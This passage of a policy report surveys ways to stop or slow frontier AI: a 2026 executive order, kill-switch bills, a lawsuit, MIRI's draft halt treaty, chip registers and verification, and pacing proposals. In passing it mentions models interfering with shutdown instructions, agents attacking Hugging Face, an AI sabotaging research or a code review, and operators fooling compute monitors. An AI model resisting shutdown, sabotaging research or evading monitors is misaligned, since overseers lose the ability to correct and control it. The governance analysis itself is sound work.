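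When reporters described this as a green light from the administration, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. That is formally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request it received as more than advice. It had just seen the government shut off a rival's two best models after, by Sacks's account, the rival turned down a request.

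The official was relying on Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

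Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using the framework as a legal basis for licensing, which is narrower than the ban on mandatory approval that the official took it to be. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. Lutnick's letter ten days later was therefore compatible with the order, and another would be too. The framework does not bind developers that stay out of it, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out.

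### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In June, officials and companies acted within days, before anyone had shown serious harm. Perez's study suggests that this is unusual. Perez had two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses between 2003 and 2026. For each incident, the models assessed whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop was feasible. Perez set the questions and the rules for resolving disagreements in advance, and decided the hard cases personally.

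Nothing stopped the system in 972 (about 80%) of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies or other private organizations, 58 were orders from agencies or governments, 41 came from courts, and 34 came from platforms or cloud providers. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

Perez then looked at why nothing had stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Usually this was legal or institutional authority (506 cases), and less often technology that nobody had built (126). The pattern varied a lot by type of case:

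| Type of case | Share of these 632 in which authority was missing |
|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% |
| Societal harm | 90% |
| Harm from information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Physical harm | 20% |
| Systems that do not act on their own | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 58% |
| Systems that act autonomously | 14% |

The last row suggests that new legal powers would do little about autonomous AI until engineers find better ways to stop it, but it provides very little evidence about software agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The row covers only 35 cases. In the 30 where technology was missing, the systems included 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents.

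The 80% figure should also be read with caution. Perez did not count a company's withdrawal of a system as a stop if the harm was already complete, so a fatal crash that lasted a few seconds counts as unstopped. Dangers that someone quietly averted seldom reach the database. The finding that authority was usually missing depends partly on classifying deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Perez acknowledges that a reader who gives more weight to the difficulty of screening such content would classify many of these cases as technical instead.

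Using two language models to code the cases adds some uncertainty. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so the models sometimes made the same mistake. These problems could shift the percentages considerably, but only very large errors would reverse the basic finding that most reported harms were not cut short.

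Perez's survey of 40 AI governance instruments covers laws, standards and company policies in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the seven with binding stop requirements, only three (the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law) apply to a running system. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. No American instrument in the survey lets a public authority halt a running system. The survey excludes export controls because they are not specific to AI. None of the binding provisions targets the development of new models. The only commitments to delay development are voluntary, such as OpenAI's.

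### Bills that would create a power to stop

Congress could fill this gap, and some members have tried. Sanders and Casar's bill, which would ban superintelligence, goes furthest. Other proposals deal with systems already running. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23 with Republican cosponsor Nathaniel Moran.

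Lieu's bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The bill would require them to be able to cut off users, stop the model from producing output and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, during which the order would stay in force, and could then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

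The evidence requirement is stricter than in June, because the Secretary would have to determine that an incident had already occurred. One category of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but others, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, require no harm. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count, so OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test, was exempt. The bill also regulates companies through the models they offer to others, and most of the agents in that attack ran on a model OpenAI did not offer to others.

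Lieu included a way to appeal an order but no rule for when an order ends. The list of possible actions does not include stopping a training run, though its wording leaves the Secretary some room to order other measures. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run as well as the finished model, but Gov. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

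None of the federal proposals has become law. Lieu's bill went to a House subcommittee. In September, Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a Senate bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators from both parties expected neither Kennedy's bill nor Sanders's ban to advance. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Members have since put forward bills to create a federal regulator, but any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

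### The lawsuit and the data center votes

Opponents of AI development can ask a court to stop it without waiting for Congress. On November 12, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported that month. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

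Those warnings make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't show that building the models breaks California law. Private plaintiffs suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law also generally have to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the harm they fear most hasn't happened yet. If they won, a judge would have to decide which models to cover and when work could resume, probably with less technical help than an agency has.

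There is some precedent for legal orders that apply to a model itself. Perez says the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo company, delete face-recognition models in 2021 because it had built them with users' photographs without proper consent. The FTC was punishing a specific past violation, whereas Public Citizen wants to stop several companies from doing something that no statute clearly prohibits. Public Citizen's case was only three weeks old in early December.

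Local governments can refuse permission to build data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures about them, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the industry in nearly every one, and the only exception, according to Capital B, was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes are weak evidence of support for halting AI, since opponents mostly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and people who use AI every day could also object to a data center next door.

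A town that blocks a new data center has no say over training runs in existing ones, and developers can look for another county or country that will let them build. But if enough places refuse, adding computing power will become slower and more expensive, which could delay larger training runs even if no one orders them to stop.

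## How a full international halt would work

A worldwide halt would need governments to agree on what to stop and to check on one another. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI, drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with 15 articles and a commentary on each. They consider human extinction a real possibility if companies keep racing toward superintelligence. Their agreement would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which the four think could take decades.

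The agreement would limit both the computing power used for training and the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the will to sign it, but in November 2025 they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so these two countries would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. The Council would set policy, control the budget and be able to admit more members. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, review training runs and decide which research is too dangerous. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

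The Council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a decision. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-country council that decided most matters by majority vote. Consensus is probably more realistic, since neither government would readily let other countries outvote it on national security. But surprise inspections also need consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would still have its intelligence services, and could take a veto as a sign that something was being hidden.

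A halt on these terms is also a very large institutional reform. Companies now decide for themselves what to train, but under the agreement they would need an international body's permission to train anything beyond a modest size.

### Which training stays legal

The rules depend on how many FLOP a training run uses:

- **Up to $10^{22}$:** Anyone may train without asking.
- **Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$:** The developer has to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance, and may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve the run in writing. The Technical Body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.
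- **Above $10^{24}$:** Nobody may train.
- **Further training of a model that predates the agreement:** Nobody may use more than $10^{23}$.

The ban's limit on training computation is well below current practice. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about six times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. The thresholds in the EU and California laws are 10 and 100 times the limit, respectively, and neither law bans training beyond them.

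Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a limit at which they expect models trained with current methods to be harmless, and left some margin for better methods.

People could keep using existing models, including those far above the limit. Older models have a separate rule because many are available for anyone to download, and no government can recall the copies. Large-scale retraining, however, still takes hardware that inspectors might find. Developers could also keep building AI for specific tasks, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or industrial robots. The Technical Body could exempt safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology from the limits, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

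Chips may keep running existing models only if inspectors can confirm that they aren't being used for anything forbidden. Otherwise, their owners must switch them off. Some services could therefore go down in the first months, even though using the models behind them would be legal.

A more serious difficulty is that existing models have improved. In August 2025, it wasn't obvious to Scher and colleagues that any existing model could do much to advance AI research. They warned that once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train the next one. If Amodei is right that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, a halt that began now would probably need inspectors to monitor what existing models are being used for, which would be considerably more intrusive than the 2025 plan.

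### Registering and concentrating the chips

The agreement measures computing power in units of one H100, an NVIDIA AI chip widely used since 2022. Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power, in one place or joined by fast connections, would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much hardware, and MIRI compares it to what a well-funded university lab might have.

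Governments would have 120 days to find all these clusters and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where possible. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Ownership would not change, and large data centers would stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

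The choice of 16 follows from the training limits. Suppose that an H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. Sixteen of them then perform

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 6.4 \times 10^{15}$$

operations a second. They take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, and about five years to reach $10^{24}$. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore pass the monitoring limit fairly easily, but would need a lot of patience to break the ban.

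Scher and colleagues make faster assumptions, with less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. Their figures for different cluster sizes show why large data centers come first:

| Size in H100s | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | When authorities should be monitoring it | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
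| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Starting to get difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

This timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the agreement's 120-day deadline. The longer period seems more believable. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts and heavy power lines that show up on satellite images. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Governments would have to find the small clusters through sales records, interviews and informants. Smuggling makes the records incomplete, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

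New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its data center, and a factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

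Allowing the chips to exist is risky because a government that expelled the inspectors could use a data center with 100,000 chips to break the training ban within hours. If the coalition had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, the same government might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues considered this and decided the benefits of existing AI were worth the shorter warning time, provided the monitoring is good and other countries are willing to act on it.

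### How better methods wear down a fixed limit

How fast a fixed limit loosens depends on how quickly training methods improve. If methods become $r$ times as efficient each year, then after $t$ years a fixed limit of $L$ FLOP allows as much effective training as

$$L \times r^t$$

would have allowed at the start. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of $r = 3$. After four years, the limit allows $3^4 = 81$ times as much effective training, so a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP achieves what once took $8.1 \times 10^{25}$. According to MIRI, only about 30 models had passed even $10^{25}$ by 2025, and GPT-4 was the first.

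The coalition could respond by lowering the limit. But to keep the ban as effective for four years, it would have to lower the threshold from $10^{24}$ to about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring now starts. The largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would shrink in proportion, from 16 chips to a fifth of one chip. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would then have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and think it would be wrong anyway. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialized AI chips and leaves consumer hardware to further research.

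How quickly this would happen is very uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a factor of 2 to 6 a year, which compounds to between 16 and about 1,300 over four years. Direct comparisons of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a median factor of about 10 a year, although the researchers considered the method quite unreliable. In December 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that the factor might even be 60 a year for catching up with abilities that other models already have. Catching up matters less to a halt than getting ahead, because the existing models would stay legal. It still matters somewhat because it would put strong models on unmonitored hardware.

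There is also evidence for slower erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. For very small runs, the gain might have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. Those runs were many millions of times smaller than the agreement would allow, so the lower figure isn't a forecast, but it suggests that limiting the size of runs would itself reduce the benefit of new methods.

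Progress can also come in sudden jumps that averages don't show. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed for the same performance to about a seventh, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years. Another idea like that could make the limits obsolete before anyone could lower them.

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The Technical Body would allow some of this work under supervision and forbid the rest. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing forbidden research.

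Banned research would often be hard to separate from permitted research. A team that sets out to improve medical diagnosis may discover a training method that improves every other model too, and nobody can tell in advance which projects will do so. The closest American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979.

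The coalition would still have to lower the limits over time, because some research would continue despite the halt. The Technical Body would test models trained with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP to find out what a given amount of computing can now achieve, and propose new limits based on the results. Since either Council member can reject these proposals, one reluctant government could let the halt gradually become less effective without breaking any rule.

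### Inspections and penalties

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. These visits are limited to 20 per country per year. Members also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

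If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. This turns Yudkowsky's 2023 demand that states be willing to bomb a rogue data center into a legal procedure. The attacking state has to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to treat an action that follows these rules as aggression.

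Scher and colleagues include a presumption that anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so the coalition doesn't have to prove what a secretive government intends. But the presumption would also cover a company that trained an oversized translation model. A strike in response would violate the requirement that protective actions be necessary and proportionate, but the attacking state first decides whether its strike meets that requirement, and the Council reviews the decision only afterward.

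States that stay out generally could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, but they could rent monitored computing power in member countries. They too could be subject to protective actions. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could detect and deter dangerous projects elsewhere, though this depends on which countries join.

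A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A country that leaves because it wants to build superintelligence would hardly cooperate. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as having American and Chinese officials install switches that could permanently shut off each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

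### Introducing the halt in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all of this at once, and sketch one possible route:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and paying for research on verification.
2. Senior officials set up secure lines of communication. The two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs.
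3. They negotiate limits and test methods of chip monitoring together.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence with those solutions in place.

Development continues until the fourth stage. The first two stages consist mostly of joint declarations, voluntary commitments and information sharing, with no binding limits on training. They are therefore much easier to accept, and they would be useful even if no halt followed. But Scher and colleagues also give good reasons not to wait. While development continues, chips spread to more places, governments may build secret data centers, and companies may train models that are dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues describe the route as hypothetical and give no dates for it.

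### What inspectors can check now

Verification involves finding out where the chips are, what people use them for, and what the resulting models can do, as MIRI divides it up. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms that rely on hardware by how close they are to working. Some of the main ones are:

| Readiness | Mechanism | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
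| Usable now | Visits to data centers | They take a lot of people |
| Usable now | Monitoring of power use | It can't by itself distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation |
| Near term | A register of chips | Someone has to set it up and keep it complete |
| Near term | Checks of a chip's location | Software versions offer limited protection against tampering |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip | No working prototype |
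| Needs research | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Too immature for the largest runs |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only with several governments' digital signatures | No prototype |

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

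On-chip metering would be more useful for enforcing a training limit. A counter inside the chip would count its operations and could stop the chip at a set total. H100s already have counters, but they exist for debugging and offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure version and another 4 years before enough chips have it. Scher and colleagues think engineers could refit existing chips in one to two years, once a secure design exists and the coalition knows where the chips are.

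Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. This is a bigger problem for remote verification than for the MIRI plan, which starts with human inspectors. They would be in the data centers continuously, with cameras and with meters for power, heat and network traffic. They could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result, and order the owner to switch off any chips they couldn't check.

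They could also slow down the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so chips on slow cables can only run finished models. Ansari warns that training methods that need less communication are advancing, which would weaken this safeguard. Software that recognizes training from patterns of power and network use is also promising. It reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but in settings where the operators cooperated. How well it would work against operators who try to fool it is largely unknown.

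Existing tools are therefore probably good enough to stop declared data centers from training new frontier models, if each government lets its rival's inspectors inside. Military and intelligence sites are a weak point, because Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access there and rely more on automated checks, which are less mature. Ansari suggests a reasonable standard for the equipment used in these checks, borrowed from nuclear inspections. Tampering must leave evidence that inspectors can find later, but it doesn't have to be impossible.

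### Why research is harder to check than hardware

A better training method may be only a few lines of code, which makes it harder to detect than a large data center with its building, power supply and cooling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than 8 H100s provide. The agreement lets anyone keep twice that much computing power unregistered. The experiments took around $10^{21}$ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which monitoring begins. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

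The problem is more manageable because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. It also helps that perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and most of them would not want to break the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

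Automation could undo much of this. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts. It would also have fewer people who might report it, and Scher ranks whistleblowers among the best ways to discover such projects.

Scher's catalog lists 28 mechanisms, of which whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering are ready to use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for whistleblower programs. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies the coalition already knows about, Scher favors automated review of their code and of what their models are working on. This would protect trade secrets better than having foreign officials read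 everything, but a reviewing AI could make mistakes, be tricked or sabotage the review.

Chip monitoring can also help enforce the research ban. Inspectors would check the code of each training run on registered chips for unfamiliar methods. A group might still make a discovery in secret, but would risk exposure by using it on a large scale. Inspectors would miss this if the group also had a large enough secret data center, and Scher considers such data centers the hardest problem.

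The system could also do harm while working as intended. Governments could use the monitoring of researchers for political repression, or stop legitimate work because officials misunderstood it. Even Scher, the agreement's lead author, is uncertain how easy it would be to verify the research restrictions it depends on.

Even an imperfectly enforced ban could help a lot. If it reduced the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a fixed limit would allow about 5 times as much effective training after four years, rather than 81 times. The halt would still weaken, but much more slowly, giving the coalition more time to adjust the limits.

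### The 2023 compute cap treaty

Two years earlier, Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a much shorter agreement in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would impose the same ban above $10^{24}$ FLOP, regulate systems above $10^{21}$, and take effect once two countries had ratified it.

Most of its provisions are looser. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later over the agency that would check the reports. They would refer suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, and could leave with six months' notice without giving up any hardware. Research would remain unrestricted. Miotti recognized that better methods would make the limit less effective and called for a review at least once a year, but with efficiency tripling annually, a yearly review would have to cut the limit by two-thirds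 each time to keep it equally strict.

Miotti's treaty was stricter in one respect, because it would prohibit possessing and using systems above the limit, as well as developing them. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, was already well above that limit, so the treaty, read literally, would have taken it out of service. Scher and colleagues would let people keep their existing models, which makes a halt less disruptive at first but leaves more powerful systems in circulation.

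Governments might find Miotti's version easier to sign because it postpones the most intrusive parts. But until they set up the agency, the United States and China would have to rely largely on each other's declarations and their own intelligence. That might be acceptable for a year or two while inspectors turned the declarations into a proper chip register, but it would be a weak basis for a halt that has to last decades.

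## Slowing development without stopping it

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with a single request: that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories want the means to slow development, but they aren't asking for a halt, or for anyone to slow down yet.

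They reason that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, which might make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. Society may then need more time, but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once.

The request was modest enough to attract signers who want different things. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described a deadly race that people must coordinate to slow down if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The signatures are good evidence that many people close to the work take runaway progress seriously, but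 they provide little evidence of how many would accept any particular limit.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei signed the statement, and in September he published a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets embedded evaluators check its safety practices from the inside.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
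3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei thinks the proposals for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. The models of that period could barely act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical abilities.

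This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but it leaves out other uses of the extra time. The 2023 letter also called for new regulators and outside audits, which governments could have started on without better models to study. Amodei himself lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

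- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** The first step of the September plan would become compulsory.
- **A speed limit:** A new model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
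- **Pacing the frontier:** Models could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three look mostly like new controls. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to use a defined administrative process to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. This would be an institutional reform, because it would take the final decision away from companies like his own. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from liability.

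Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic's leaders would stop development if they no longer believed the third. The first reason also counts against a long slowdown, though less strongly. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of a year or two that China didn't join could erase the lead. He hopes export controls will preserve it while the United States negotiates.

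### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

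A mandatory waiting period needs rules for which models it covers and when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a fairly complete design. The developer sends an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact parameters. For a fixed number of days after that, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The rule applies whenever a model is substantially more capable than the last one that completed its wait. Comparing it with that model, rather than with the last one trained, makes it harder to avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

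Research continues during the wait, because staff keep using the previous model, which may be only slightly worse, and the developer can keep training the new one. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing.

A longer wait would close some of this gap. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in August that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. They argue that the wait would slow research and also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals.

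### Caps on computing power for research

Another approach is to limit the computing power used to improve AI, whichever model does the work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system in which a company logs the chip-hours used by every job on its chips. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In one example, a cap reduces capabilities research from 66 percent of the computing power to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent under the cap.

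The sorting is the weak point, because a company under a cap has a strong incentive to describe its capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough against a company that tries to cheat, for instance by buying computing power elsewhere. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

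Lifland and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of these judgments. They would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether the safety research was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all of the code and results from it. Any capabilities research labeled as safety research would also go to its competitors.

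Progress would continue because researchers would find ways to do more with each chip and companies would keep buying chips. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, 20 percent of it would equal the original 66 percent in about 21 months. A cap set as a percentage therefore has to tighten over time. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure how capable the models are and adjust the percentages accordingly.

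Labs could take computing power for safety research from customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its computing power among all three. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent in one scenario, and from 25 percent to 14 percent in another. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best reduced the chance by at most about one more percentage point.

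If Gan is right, much of the benefit of a research cap is available without slowing research. But Gan assumed the starting risks, and the result depends on how much safety knowledge researchers can gain from extra computing power. If they mainly need time to think, or better ideas, taking chips from customers would help much less.

### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on November 22. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen after pretraining, the first stage of its training:

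$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of text fragments, called tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is $e^L$, so log-perplexity and loss are the same. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50 percent.

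Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He also expects today's main ways of auditing alignment to get worse. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

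A loss limit has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it doesn't loosen when pretraining methods improve. A company that finds a more efficient method reaches the limit sooner. This matters more than outsiders had realized. According to Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. California's SB 53 starts to apply at that level.

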